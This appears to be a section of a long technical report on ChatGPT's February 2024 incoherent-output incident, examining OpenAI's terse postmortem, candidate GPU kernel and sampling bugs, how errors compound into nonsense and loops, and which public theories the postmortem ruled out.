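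The Mail & Guardian's *‘Haunted’ ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) describes the optimization as a "software tweak". That is accurate but less specific, since a tweak could also be a new temperature setting or a change to ChatGPT's standing instructions.

### Which numbers were "slightly wrong"?

OpenAI then explained that language models generate text by "randomly sampling words based in part on probabilities". ChatGPT does this when it is working normally, so the randomness itself was not the bug. In the butter example, a correct random draw at T = 1 gives "toast", "bread" or "pan" more than 99% of the time. OpenAI did not explain "in part". It may have meant that settings such as temperature and top-p also affect the choice.

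The next few sentences are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI wrote that a model's language consists of "numbers that map to tokens", that the bug was in the step where the model "chooses these numbers", and that it chose "slightly wrong numbers". Taken literally, these are the token numbers, but those are only labels, so "slightly wrong" has a useful meaning only if it refers to values such as probabilities or logits.

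Readers understood the passage differently. One asked online whether the system had converted ChatGPT's tokens into the wrong words. In the reader's invented example, tokens 451, 621 and 9800 should have meant "I love ice" but were turned into "Is there lake". Gizmodo reported that the bug was in the step where the model "chooses these probabilities". OpenAI had not written that, but it may well have meant it. Morikawa also used "numbers" to refer to probabilities, telling Gergely that the model's calculations end in a list of numbers, each giving the probability of a possible next token.

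The butter example shows how much depends on the interpretation. There are at least three places where a number could go wrong:

- **The scores.** Suppose a faulty kernel gives "roof" a logit of 4 instead of 0. Its probability rises from 0.006 to 0.236, and the software writes "She spread butter on the roof" almost a quarter of the time, even though the random draw works perfectly.
- **The draw.** The logits and probabilities are correct, and "toast" has its proper 0.837, but the software makes a mistake in selecting from the list and returns the number for "roof".
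- **The conversion to text.** The software correctly selects "toast" and adds its number to the input, but shows the user a different word.

The reader's "Is there lake" example belongs with the conversion errors, which fit the evidence worst. OpenAI placed the bug in the step where the model chooses numbers, before they are converted to words. A conversion error would also leave the model's own input intact, so the model would continue a sensible answer about toast while the user saw unrelated words, probably from the first line. The answer about curtains, however, was correct for more than a hundred words before its subject and argument gradually became incoherent.

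Deciding between bad scores and a bad draw is harder. If the software had picked tokens without regard to their probabilities, the curtain answer should have contained fragments of computer code and foreign scripts mid-sentence. Instead, most of its wrong words were English and fitted the grammar, at least loosely. In "window topography", for example, the second word is strange, but a noun belongs in that position. This suggests that the system was still using much of what the model had calculated. Slightly wrong scores could have had this effect, and so could a draw that generally followed the probabilities but picked unlikely tokens too often.

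The sentence about kernels doesn't show which step failed, because different GPU kernels can calculate the logits, turn them into probabilities, and carry out the draw. OpenAI may also have used "the step where the model chooses" loosely to mean everything between reading the text so far and producing the next token.

Most of the Language Log commenters who tried to interpret the postmortem assumed an error in calculation. One thought that OpenAI had run ChatGPT with too little numerical precision. Another suggested that the system had rounded many tiny probabilities to zero, leaving only a few kinds of answer. Both are reasonable guesses, but OpenAI mentioned neither precision nor rounding. "Slightly wrong numbers" most naturally means wrong scores, but OpenAI's text does not rule out a faulty draw.

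### "Certain GPU configurations"

In the most informative sentence of the postmortem, OpenAI wrote that inference kernels "produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations". Without this sentence, a reader could easily conclude that the model itself had changed, because OpenAI otherwise wrote about how "the model processes language" and what "the model chose". OpenAI never stated that the weights were unchanged, but its description of the kernels makes that a fairly safe inference.

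"Configurations" could refer to the type of GPU, the number sharing a model, or the way they were connected. Morikawa told Gergely that OpenAI got GPUs from wherever it could and soon had them in many regions around the world, so its setups could easily have varied. But Morikawa did not describe how the machines differed, and readers can't tell from the interview which configurations failed.

A fault limited to some machines would explain why ChatGPT worked normally for some people while others were posting gibberish. It would also explain why the forum user's second conversation failed and the third seemed fine, if the system had sent the third to different GPUs. But these reports don't confirm OpenAI's explanation, because they would also fit a change that OpenAI was introducing gradually or an intermittent error on all machines.

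### What is missing

OpenAI ended by writing that it had "rolled out a fix" and confirmed that the incident was over, but it did not describe the fix. It could have restored the old software, corrected the kernels or taken the affected GPUs out of use. Each would have stopped the nonsense but left different risks. If OpenAI only restored the old version, for instance, the same bug could return when engineers next tried the optimization.

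OpenAI also did not explain how it confirmed that the fix worked. Counting failed requests would not have detected the incoherent answers, so the company would have needed to read or automatically assess some answers, or compare the kernels' results with correct ones.

OpenAI did not name a model in its postmortem. ITPro reported that users complained mainly about GPT-4, but OpenAI neither confirmed that GPT-4 was affected nor ruled out GPT-3.5. It mentioned only ChatGPT, so developers who used its models in their own products through the API could not tell whether they had received faulty answers too. OpenAI also did not say what share of users or conversations was affected.

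OpenAI also did not explain how the change got through testing. Its reference to certain configurations suggests that the company may have tested the kernels only on GPUs where they worked. Or its tests may have measured speed and crashes without checking whether long answers made sense. These possibilities call for different precautions, and OpenAI did not announce any.

### Comparison with OpenAI's other reports

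OpenAI's later write-ups are usually more specific. The table compares seven incidents, with times in Pacific time.

| Incident | Cause given | Extent given | Steps against a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2024 | Kernels gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations | No figure | None |
| 17 June 2024 | An inference engine issue, stalled software and a bug that emptied answers | 11:39 to 14:02; most requests failed at one point | Better monitoring, closer match between test and live systems, faster reversal of changes |
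| 11 December 2024 | New monitoring software overloaded the system that manages OpenAI's machines | 15:16 to 19:38; all services | Five measures, including more gradual releases |
| 19 February 2025 | A misconfigured experiment caused a surge in traffic | 09:48 to 11:19; blank answers for many users | Stricter checks on risky experiments, automatic notices of relevant changes |
| 9–10 June 2025 | An operating-system update cut GPU servers off from the network | About 35% of ChatGPT requests failed at the peak | No more automatic daily updates, an audit of server settings |
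| 9 July 2025 | A faulty code change | About 20 minutes for one model and 35 for ChatGPT search | Unspecified safeguards |
| 25 July 2026 | An incompatible settings update, which an automated system then reapplied | 01:59 to 02:50 and 04:24 to 04:58; some users | Compatibility checks, longer monitoring, a repair to the blocking system |

The longest of these, OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), runs to more than 1,000 words and explains why testing had not caught the problem. OpenAI had tried the new monitoring software on a test cluster and found no fault, but the software overloaded only clusters above a certain size. Services then kept working for a while on stored network addresses, so OpenAI continued the rollout before the damage was obvious. The February explanation has no comparable paragraph, so readers cannot tell from it whether OpenAI had tried the kernels on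 the GPU configurations that failed.

A useful report can be short. OpenAI's report on the February 2025 outage gives the cause, exact times and two planned improvements in about 200 words. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) is shorter still, but it names the affected model and gives the length of the disruption.

OpenAI's *Elevated errors on ChatGPT* (2024), about the June 2024 outage, is the most interesting comparison because part of the trouble was in the inference engine. OpenAI wrote only one line about that part, saying that "an inference engine issue" had led it to reverse a change, and gave no details of the issue. It described the network requests that stalled after the reversal in much more detail. The company may have been especially reluctant to describe the software that runs its models, or may have thought that the stalled requests mattered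 more to users.

The June outage also included conversations that appeared successful but usually contained empty answers. OpenAI promised a monitor for shortened responses, which could catch that fault in future. It would have done little to detect the February gibberish, since many of those answers were very long.

OpenAI has some fair excuses for the brevity of its February postmortem. The other six reports all came later, and OpenAI may have raised its standards by then. Failed requests are also much easier to count than incoherent answers, so the company may not have known how many people had the problem. Details of kernels and hardware can be commercially sensitive too. In a 2025 report on its own faults, the AI company Anthropic wrote that it didn't usually share so much about its infrastructure (quoted in Willison, 2025).

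These excuses don't explain every omission. OpenAI could have named the affected models without revealing how its kernels worked, and it could have promised to test future changes on every GPU configuration it used. It was willing to discuss GPU trouble in June 2025, when it named the network program that had restarted on its GPU servers and described how this had disconnected them. By July 2026, it was using separate headings for impact, root cause, resolution and prevention (OpenAI, 2026). The February 2024 postmortem includes a cause and a bare statement that the company fixed it, but hardly anything about impact and nothing about prevention.

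### An account that outsiders could not check

No fuller explanation from OpenAI or its staff appears to be public. VentureBeat reported that the ChatGPT account on X shared a screenshot of the postmortem, but the post added no detail. OpenAI has expanded on a brief explanation in another case. After it withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in spring 2025, it published an explanation that Willison criticised as "relatively thin". It then published a much more detailed account of how it created and tested model updates, which Willison welcomed.

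The explanation of the February 2024 incident therefore rests on OpenAI's word. Before the postmortem appeared, the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *ChatGPT has gone berserk*, refused to speculate about the cause because nobody outside OpenAI knew it. The postmortem gave a cause, but outsiders had no way to test it. Yuan and colleagues could measure the effects of different GPUs because they had open models to run. To do the same here, researchers would have needed GPT-4's weights, OpenAI's kernels from before and after the change, and the right arrangement of GPUs, none of which OpenAI released.

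Press coverage doesn't supply the details missing from OpenAI's explanation. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists articles about the episode from at least five outlets, including VentureBeat and The Daily Beast. These articles are good evidence that ChatGPT produced nonsense, but reporters had only OpenAI's statement about the cause, so the explanation has a single source even though many articles repeat it.

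OpenAI's general claim that a calculation went wrong on some GPUs is credible, because the company had access to the machines and their records and blamed its own change. But it also had an interest in making the fault sound small, and "slightly wrong numbers" is a mild description of a failure that turned advice about curtains into "A roll in wonder and command on ship." Anything more specific, such as which calculation failed, is guesswork.

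## How a hardware-dependent calculation error can produce fluent nonsense

OpenAI never named the defect in its kernels, so this section discusses only possible causes. Different errors would affect the text in different ways, and users posted enough bad answers to test each possibility. A good candidate has to allow for answers that stay correct for a hundred words or more, wrong words that still roughly fit the grammar, and text that repeats in loops. It also has to involve code that works on some arrangements of GPUs and fails on others.

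### Token numbers that shift

Engineers who split a model across several GPUs often split its vocabulary as well. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, eight processors divide a list of 201,088 tokens. The first holds the embeddings of tokens 0 to 25,135, the second holds those of tokens 25,136 to 50,271, and so on. Engineers can divide the calculation of logits in the same way. Each GPU then has scores only for its own tokens, and the software has to gather the scores before it can sample. *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which sampling took 20–38% of the time per token on systems of this kind. The measurements are more recent than the incident, but they show why engineers might want to optimize sampling.

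Combining scores from several GPUs can mix up the token numbers. *vocab_parallel_embedding*, a documentation page for the popular open-source inference engine vLLM, gives a small example. The vocabulary has 1,010 original tokens and 16 added ones, and the software pads it with empty places to a length of 1,088. With one GPU, every original token's position matches its number. With two GPUs, each gets 544 places, but the first holds only tokens 0 to 511, followed by the added tokens and padding, so token 512 ends up at position 544. vLLM uses a table to convert the positions back into token numbers.

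If an engineer forgot that table, the code would pass a test on one GPU, but on two GPUs it would return token 544 whenever it should have returned token 512.

If an error shifted every token number, even by one, the first word of every answer would be wrong, because neighbouring numbers belong to unrelated tokens. The curtain answer begins with a long correct passage, which rules this out. A partial shift, as in the vLLM example, would be less obvious. Common tokens tend to have low numbers, so most short, everyday words would still be correct, while rarer ones would be replaced by unrelated text. But each affected word would be wrong every time. The curtain answer repeatedly gets "blackout" and "sheer" right, and its later nonsense consists largely of common words, so a shift in token numbers is probably the weakest candidate.

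### Logits divided by the wrong number

A commenter called SusanC passed on a theory about a division error at Language Log. Suppose eight GPUs each produce a copy of a logit, and the software adds the copies and divides by eight to get the average. If an engineer wrote the eight into the code as a fixed number, the result is correct only when the model runs on eight GPUs. With four, the sum is half as large but the software still divides it by eight, so every logit is half its proper value. This has the same effect as doubling the temperature.

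The table applies this invented bug to the sentence "She spread butter on the", with the temperature set to 1.

| GPUs in use | Logits multiplied by | Equivalent temperature | Chance of "toast" | Chance of "roof" or "ment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0.5 | 98.0% | 0.005% |
| 8 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 83.7% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 73.4% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 58.0% | 7.7% |

Real engines need safeguards against similar mistakes. *VLLM custom allreduce 实现* (dingfen, 2024), a blog post about the vLLM engine's code, reproduces one. Some layers of a model add a fixed number, called a bias, to each sum. When vLLM splits the calculation of a sum across several GPUs, only the first one adds the bias. If eight GPUs each added it, a sum of 10 with a bias of 2 would come to 26 instead of 12, though the same code would still give the right answer on a single GPU.

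A large scaling error does not fit the transcripts. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) quotes text that a model generated at a high temperature, including "detached speeches tailor hello cellular networks early Symbol", which has no grammar connecting the words. The curtain answer is never that ungrammatical, even in its last paragraph.

A mild error fits the output much better. At many points in a sentence, only one token makes sense, and its lead is too big for a slight flattening of the probabilities to matter. Where several words are possible, the model picks an odd one more often, which could produce "window topography". If ChatGPT also used top-p, the filter would have removed many of the worst choices. In the butter example, top-p at 0.9 excludes "roof" and "ment" even at a temperature of 2.

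Flatter probabilities could also help explain the mixture of Spanish, English and French. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) examines 15 answers that a model was supposed to write in Chinese. At the points where it switched language, an average of 3.56 tokens had passed the top-p filter, compared with 1.61 elsewhere. There were only nine switches, so the averages are rough, but it makes sense that a foreign word is more likely to be chosen when many words are eligible.

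This explanation may work only for a narrow range of errors. According to *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models changed from meaningful text to nonsense around a particular temperature, which was the same across model sizes. If GPT-4 behaved similarly, a scaling error would have had to bring its effective temperature close to its own transition point to produce answers that began well and then failed. A much smaller error would have gone unnoticed, and a much larger one would have ruined the first sentence.

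### Rounding of small probabilities

Two other Language Log commenters suspected rounding. Hans Adler blamed too little numerical precision. Daniel Barkalow thought the system had rounded a huge number of good but individually unlikely answers down to zero, leaving only the kinds of answer that vary very little.

Top-k and top-p deliberately remove unlikely tokens, which normally makes text safer and duller. Barkalow's version could therefore lead to loops, but it doesn't explain "Schwittendly", which must have started with a very unlikely token.

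Rounding small probabilities up would do more damage than rounding them down. Suppose the software gives every token a probability of at least one in a million. For 100,000 unlikely tokens, those minimums add up to 0.1. After the software rescales the total to 1, about one in eleven sampled tokens would come from this group, and nearly all of them would not fit the context. The text would become incoherent within a sentence or two.

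Rounding could also distort the random draw. The software can select a token by adding up probabilities until the running total passes a random number. If it keeps only three digits, adding 0.00005 to 0.950 gives 0.950, so the total stays there however many such probabilities it adds. A random number of 0.97 would then match no token, and badly written code might return the last token in the list. This would happen often enough to spoil an answer, but the same token would keep appearing, which the published screenshots don't show.

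Ordinary loss of precision seems too weak to be the cause. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers flipped single bits, the ones and zeros that make up a number, while GPUs ran language models. Flips in the lowest bits, which change a number only slightly, were almost harmless. The two highest bits were the most sensitive. Adler's theory would need a much worse error than a few missing digits, such as software reading numbers stored in one format as if they were in another.

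### GPUs that draw different random numbers

Each GPU, or the program controlling it, may make the random draw itself. This avoids sending the result to the other GPUs, but every draw has to select the same token. Computers usually generate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and two generators with the same seed produce the same sequence. vLLM's guide to repeatable output, *Reproducibility*, says the engine sets a seed by default because some features need different workers to sample the same tokens.

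If the seeds differ, one GPU may pick "toast" and another "bread". With the probabilities in the butter example, two independent draws would differ 28% of the time, and eight would all match 24% of the time.

The effect on the next step depends on how the GPUs divide the vocabulary. In vLLM's code, each GPU looks up the latest token only if that token belongs to its part of the vocabulary. Otherwise it contributes zeros, and the software adds all the contributions. Suppose GPU A holds "toast" and GPU B holds "bread". If A drew "toast" and B drew "bread", the model receives the sum of both embeddings, a blend of two words. If A drew "bread" and B drew "toast", both contribute zeros and the model receives no word.

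A model running on several GPUs could produce very strange text if their random number generators were out of step, even if its weights and logits were fine a moment earlier. This would not happen on a single GPU. However, an ordinary paragraph has many places where several words are possible, so mismatched seeds should have caused trouble in the first sentence or two of the curtain answer. If the generators instead started in step and one later used an extra random number, the text should have broken down at a definite point and stayed broken. But the curtain answer got worse gradually, and the sun-dried tomato recipe returned to sensible advice after its first lapse.

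### A wrong shortlist of tokens

Top-k and top-p both depend on finding the most likely tokens. The usual method is to sort the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, which is inefficient on GPUs, as *Qrita* (2026) points out. Faster methods avoid the full sort, but a mistake in one of them could exclude likely tokens or include unlikely ones. Anthropic found a fault of this kind in its own systems in 2025.

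Splitting the vocabulary across GPUs creates more opportunities for error. Ruiz and colleagues propose a method in which the software adds random noise to each logit and takes the token with the highest total, which is mathematically equivalent to sampling from the softmax probabilities. For example, "toast" might get noise of 0.37 and "bread" 2.97. Their totals would be 5.37 and 5.97, so the software would choose "bread". Each GPU has to share only its best total and the corresponding token number, rather than all its logits.

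The GPUs must wait for each other before the final comparison. Otherwise, the software could miss a candidate that had not arrived yet, or use one from the previous step. Whether this happened would depend on timing, which is affected by the number of GPUs and the connections between them. OpenAI may have used a different method in 2024, but any system that combines candidates from several GPUs has to deal with this problem.

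Losing the best token is often harmless. If "toast" disappears from the butter example, "bread" has a 70% chance and "pan" 26%, and either makes an acceptable sentence. The damage is worse when only one word fits. An occasional loss of this kind would produce near misses such as "window topography", where "topography" fits the grammar but not the meaning. If junk tokens sometimes got onto the list, the model could also produce invented words, because after one strange fragment it would be completing a word that doesn't exist.

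Occasional errors in the token shortlist would therefore fit the curtain answer well. If the best token had been missing at every step, even the simplest phrases would have come out wrong.

### An error earlier in the model

The fault could also have occurred before the system calculated any logits. A model has dozens of layers, and GPUs may exchange partial sums several times in each one. If a kernel loses one of those sums or adds an old one, the logits will be wrong even if the sampling code works.

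Connections between GPUs can also cause problems. vLLM's *all_reduce_utils*, documentation for the code that combines results from several GPUs, notes that a broken driver (the software that controls a GPU) may report that two GPUs can read each other's memory when they can't. vLLM therefore has one GPU process write to the other's memory and checks that both read the same result.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) studied errors inside three open models by flipping one bit at a time and measuring the effect on 13 kinds of task. They always took the most likely token, so any difference came from the fault rather than chance. On average, accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points. Errors in early and middle layers often faded as later layers processed them, but errors in the last three or four layers did more harm. If a brief calculation error did not change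 the current token, the rest of the answer normally continued as before.

One of the three models, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sometimes switched after a fault from English to Chinese, the two main languages in its training data. The Spanglish answers may have had a similar cause, although nobody knows what language the users had asked for.

A single flipped bit is a much smaller fault than a bad kernel, which can repeat the same error for every token. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, tested lasting damage by setting some of the weights in small models to zero. A kernel that returned zeros for part of a calculation would have much the same effect, although zeroed weights are not a serving fault. More than half of the damaged models' answers had at least one language problem, including unclear meaning, drifting off topic and repetition.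 ChatGPT's output in February 2024 showed all three of these problems.

The experiment is a limited guide to ChatGPT. Most of the models had only about a billion weights, and in a model with seven billion, damage to a single layer had no detectable effect. The answers also stopped at 80 tokens, too early to reproduce the slow decline of the curtain answer.

Jerry Packard, a Language Log commenter, likened ChatGPT's answers to Wernicke's aphasia. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) offers some support for this comparison, since damage aimed at parts linked to Wernicke-type symptoms more often harmed coherence and relevance. But Roll and colleagues, who compared damaged models with people who have aphasia, found that the overall pattern of symptoms in the models was largely different from that in people. One therefore cannot infer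 from Packard's comparison which part of ChatGPT failed.

Very large errors inside the model are an unlikely cause, because the answer would probably stop or collapse at once. Such errors can produce values like "not a number", the result of an impossible calculation, which then spread through the layers (*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, 2026). Small errors at every step would be consistent with an answer that starts coherently, because they would change the token only where the choice was already close or the error was unusually large.

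Such errors may also have affected answers that looked normal. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) reports on bit flips in the key–value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. Most flips changed the answers without making them incoherent. In one test, a policy required the model to refuse a request, but after 11 of 30 flips at one bit position, it added a medical claim following the refusal. If the ChatGPT fault was inside the model, some users may have received readable but incorrect answers and had no reason to post a screenshot.

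### How one bad token leads to more

A fault that affects only a few tokens can still ruin a long answer. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a 300-token answer contains no wrong tokens is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The model also uses every token it has produced as input for the next one, so the first wrong token can make further mistakes more likely.

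A constant error rate can also produce failures that look very different. At 1% per token, about one answer in ten would go wrong within the first ten tokens, while 13% would reach 200 tokens without an error, roughly where the curtain answer made its first clear mistakes. The same fault could spoil the "overgrown" answer almost immediately and leave another user with two good paragraphs. At 5%, fewer than one answer in 20,000 would reach 200 tokens without an error. A rare or mild fault therefore fits the reports of good openings better than one that caused a serious error at every step.

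Similar arithmetic appears in a well-known argument that language models cannot write long texts reliably. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) rejects that argument because models do write coherent texts of several pages. It points out that only a few key tokens carry much risk, while grammar and context make most of the others almost certain. The objection is fair for a model that is working properly, but a faulty kernel could corrupt an easy token as readily as a difficult one. The simple formula may therefore be a better guide to when the first error appears in that case, though it is less useful for judging how much harm the error does.

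Some errors do little harm. After the odd phrase "window topography", the next sentence can still be about curtains, but "This stylizing of the spots more in your mettle" leaves no clear subject to return to. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction in its mathematical model, where drift begins only once the text has taken on a meaning from which the right answer can no longer be recovered, and errors accumulate from then on.

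There is good evidence that mistakes in a model's own text lead to more mistakes. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that when 15% of a model's earlier statements were wrong, only about half of its later ones were right. Difficult questions could also explain this by causing errors throughout an answer, so the researchers changed the correctness of the earlier text themselves, and this affected what the model wrote next. Errors across the whole text had about twice the effect of those in the last ten statements.

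*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a similar test on a task with many turns. The more errors researchers inserted into the history, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, did not. GPT-4 Turbo was not a thinking model. Both studies measured whether statements or results were correct, not whether sentences made sense, so they support the general idea but did not reproduce the gibberish.

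Models can also recover from errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that inserted errors reduced success rates by an average of 78.1 points in models with fewer than 30 billion weights, but by 41.7 points in most larger ones. In the experiments in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models corrected an inserted error in 27% of cases without being prompted. The tomato recipe seems to include such a recovery. But those experiments inserted errors into the text of models that were otherwise working properly. ChatGPT had to recover while the same fault might still be producing new errors, which would make a lasting recovery much harder.

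Besides compounding, a switch between kernels could explain a good opening, since engines often use different kernels for different amounts of data. For example, vLLM prefers one method of adding up results across GPUs for small and large amounts and another for those in between, and the upper boundary depends on whether there are four GPUs or eight. A bug in only one method would come and go as the number of requests changed. Similarly, a kernel that processes the text so far might work until that text reached a certain length. The "overgrown" answer failed early, which makes a simple length limit less likely, though the chat before that question may have been long.

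### Why some answers looped

Loops are harder to explain than odd words. Raising the temperature normally makes repetition less likely because it gives every alternative a better chance. A bug that only flattened the probabilities should therefore have broken up a loop such as the phrase "'overgrown' is 'overgrown'", which continued for dozens of repeats.

The bug could have made the output either repetitive or incoherent. In the table above, the same mistake doubles the logits on 16 GPUs and halves them on four, so some machines would choose tokens too cautiously and others too freely. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* describes repetitive text at low temperatures and incomprehensible text at high ones. A wrong shortlist could also cause either problem. If it contained a junk token, the answer might turn strange. If it contained only one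 token, the system would have to choose it, which is the same as greedy decoding and often causes loops.

Alternatively, one bad token may be enough to start a loop. If a user asks for a synonym for "overgrown" and a fault puts "overgrown" in the answer instead of a different word, this starts a pattern, and the easiest continuation is to repeat the word again. Some parts of a language model, known as induction heads, find an earlier passage that resembles the current one and make the token that followed it more likely. They help the model copy names and follow examples, but *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory that loops occur when induction heads dominate the logits and outweigh the rest of the model. It also describes another kind of loop, in which the model's attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks.

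Once a model starts repeating itself, the loop can be hard to break. *LoopGuard* (2026) cites evidence that repetition strengthens itself while the model runs. Some researchers attribute this tendency to repetition in the training text and others to the structure of the trained network. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) says that studies so far have not settled the question.

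Incoherence and loops can also arise without a hardware fault. *Mirostat* (2020), a paper on controlling how surprising a model's text is, found that long texts could become repetitive (a "boredom trap") or incoherent (a "confusion trap") under some top-k and top-p settings. By 2024, though, loops had become less common in models trained to follow instructions, according to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025). Ordinary bad luck in sampling is therefore a poor explanation for so many loops in one day. The fault more likely triggered a weakness that ChatGPT already had.

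An occasional wrong shortlist or a small error earlier in the model can explain all three symptoms: good openings, near misses and loops. Mild flattening of the probabilities explains the first two but doesn't fully explain the loops on its own. The transcripts don't favour any of these explanations strongly enough to identify the defect. OpenAI said the bug was in the step where the model "chooses these numbers", which slightly favours the shortlist explanation.

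### Similar bugs in public inference engines

The 2025 study by Liu and colleagues shows what kinds of mistake engineers make. The researchers collected closed bug reports for five inference engines, including vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, up to 1 December 2024. They took a random sample from each engine and discarded reports that were not real bugs or had too little information, which left 929. Two researchers developed categories from half of these, then classified the other half independently and agreed closely on both symptoms and causes.

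Most of the bugs, 664, appeared while the engine was serving a model, rather than during installation or conversion of the model's files. Crashes were the most common symptom at this stage, with 363 cases, but 121 bugs led to unexpected output. In 102 of those, the problem was in the generated text.

| What was wrong with the text | Bugs | Share of 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled characters | 37 | 36% |
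| Meaningless content | 20 | 20% |
| Different output in different setups, with randomness turned off | 17 | 17% |
| Abnormal length, including answers that never stop | 15 | 15% |
| Repetition | 13 | 13% |

ChatGPT's incoherent answers in February 2024 mostly fell into the categories of meaningless content and repetition, and some were far too long. The published screenshots did not typically show garbled characters, the most common problem among the 102 bugs in the table.

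Across all stages, Liu and colleagues linked unexpected output to 145 causes. They classed 88 of these, or 61%, as functionality problems, meaning errors in the engine's code. This broad category includes faulty kernels but also many ordinary programming mistakes. Another 26 causes involved configuration, 15 the surrounding hardware and software, 13 input and output handling, and three the management of memory and other resources.

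Several of the bugs resemble the possible causes of ChatGPT's failure. In one version of vLLM, engineers had failed to synchronize the random seeds of workers that ran different parts of the same model. Another vLLM bug, in the code that encodes word order, changed the output tokens. In TensorRT-LLM, a mismatch between two number formats produced incorrect tokens, which is close to the stronger version of Adler's theory. A bug in the engine llama.cpp affected sampling directly, because simultaneous requests shared a value that should have been separate for each request.

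vLLM also had trouble with machines that contained different types of GPU. It failed to detect that the GPUs had different capabilities, and so allocated resources wrongly. This is a real example of a bug that depends on the GPU configuration, but the reported symptom was the wrong allocation, not bad text.

The study can't show which candidate was most likely at OpenAI, because it counts reports, and users are more likely to report a crash than a slightly odd sentence. Unsynchronized workers caused three of the 432 functionality problems and numerical mistakes caused 17, but neither figure measures how often such bugs occur in a private system with different code and many more GPUs.

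## Which public explanations the postmortem ruled out

Users, journalists and researchers offered more than a dozen explanations for the gibberish, most of them before OpenAI gave its own. They had to infer the cause from ChatGPT's answers because they could not see the machines that produced them.

OpenAI's postmortem rules out a theory only if its account is accurate and complete, and nobody outside the company can check that. It is also vague about what set off the fault. "An optimization to the user experience" could mean faster replies, preparation for a new model or work on a new feature. Someone who blamed a new feature could be wrong about how the text went bad but right about why OpenAI had changed its software that day. The published answers help because they are evidence that does not depend on OpenAI's word.

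### A temperature set too high

Most outlets that discussed causes mentioned temperature. Ars Technica attributed the idea to unnamed experts, and TechRadar to paying users. ITPro quoted a user who wrote that temperatures over 1 made the output "fairly unpredictable" and that over 1.5 it was "almost completely unstable". Developers using OpenAI's API could choose any temperature from 0 to 2, but ChatGPT hid the setting, so its users could not check it. A commenter in a Slashdot discussion of the Ars Technica article guessed that OpenAI had accidentally released a development version with a higher temperature.

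A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Gibberish being generated by GPT4 Chat completions in the Playground*, shows what GPT-4 wrote when the temperature really was too high. A user of the Playground, a web page where developers can adjust a model's settings, had asked GPT-4 to summarize an article about Intel processors. The temperature was 2, and top-p was 1, which excludes no tokens. The user had started at a temperature of 1.2 and reported the same problem there. At 1.0, GPT-4 produced a coherent summary.

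One of the bad answers begins "This is an academic report enclosing knockewear", where the seventh word is the first invented one. It then mixes scraps of computer code, Korean letters and a Chinese character into the English text. The curtain answer begins well and contains no code or foreign script.

That comparison counts against a very high temperature with no filter, but not against a smaller increase. The loops in the output are also hard to explain by a higher temperature. Another Slashdot commenter thought the output did look like the result of a high temperature, but listed "tedious and repetitive" text as a symptom of a low one.

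The postmortem rules out the theory that someone set the temperature too high. The software passes the temperature to the kernels, and correct kernels would apply a bad value in the same way on every GPU. OpenAI instead blamed kernels that gave incorrect results on some GPU configurations. People who recognised the symptoms of a high temperature may still have been right about what was happening to the probabilities, since a kernel that wrongly shrinks the logits produces the same probabilities as a higher temperature. A commenter on *can someone explain to me what went wrong with chatgpt* suggested something like this after reading the postmortem.

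### Lost context and the memory feature

Ars Technica also reported speculation that ChatGPT had suddenly lost the history of its conversations. In a similar earlier case, Microsoft's Bing Chat became obtuse and belligerent soon after its launch in early 2023, reportedly because long conversations pushed its standing instructions out of the text the model could take into account.

A week before the ChatGPT incident, MIT (2024) publicised research on a related problem in the key–value cache, which stores earlier results. When the cache fills up, some systems discard the oldest entries, which can make the model fail.

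Both problems arise in long conversations. But in the thread *Weird chatgpt bug, typing words without any sense*, the curtain answer seems to have followed a single short question, and another user's new conversation failed within four prompts. When the user who received the curtain answer asked where it had gone wrong, ChatGPT picked out a phrase from that answer, so it still had the history of the chat.

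OpenAI's explanation rules out an ordinary overflow of this kind. A faulty kernel could still have read the wrong cache entries, and the model would then have lost part of its context even in a short chat. This is less likely if the bug was only in the step where the model "chooses these numbers", but OpenAI may have used that phrase loosely.

Ars Technica also mentioned ChatGPT's memory feature, which was new in February 2024, as a possible cause. The feature lets ChatGPT carry details from one conversation into another, such as the fact that the user has a dog. A bug in it could supply the wrong details, and ChatGPT might then give advice about a dog the user does not own. But the advice should still be in normal English, and the bug should affect only people with the feature.

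The postmortem rules out a bug in ChatGPT's memory feature as the direct cause of the gibberish, but the feature could still have been the reason for the optimization. Remembered details make the model's input longer, and engineers might have changed the kernels to process longer inputs faster. There is no evidence that they did, but OpenAI's wording is consistent with it.

### A new or damaged model

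According to Ars Technica, some experts suspected that OpenAI was testing a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that had unexpected bugs. TechTalks' *Why you should be concerned about ChatGPT’s weird behavior* (2024) also raised the possibility that an experiment on the model was responsible. Entrepreneur reported that when Marcus ran a poll on X about the cause, most respondents chose "corrupted weights".

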